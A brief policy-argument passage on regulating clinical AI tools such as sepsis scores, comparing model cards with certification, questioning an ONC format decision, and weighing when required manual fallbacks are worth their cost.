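Model cards would delay a useful tool much less than certification would. The developer of a sepsis score should already know what it predicts and which patients it learned from, so the extra work is mostly writing this down and keeping it current. ONC may be right that the required format was too costly, but it could have shortened the list or dropped the duty to show it to every clinician and still given hospitals the facts they need before they buy. The case against requiring a fallback is stronger when the fallback is expensive, as with NATS's 200 typists, than when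 it is a paper score and an annual practice shift.
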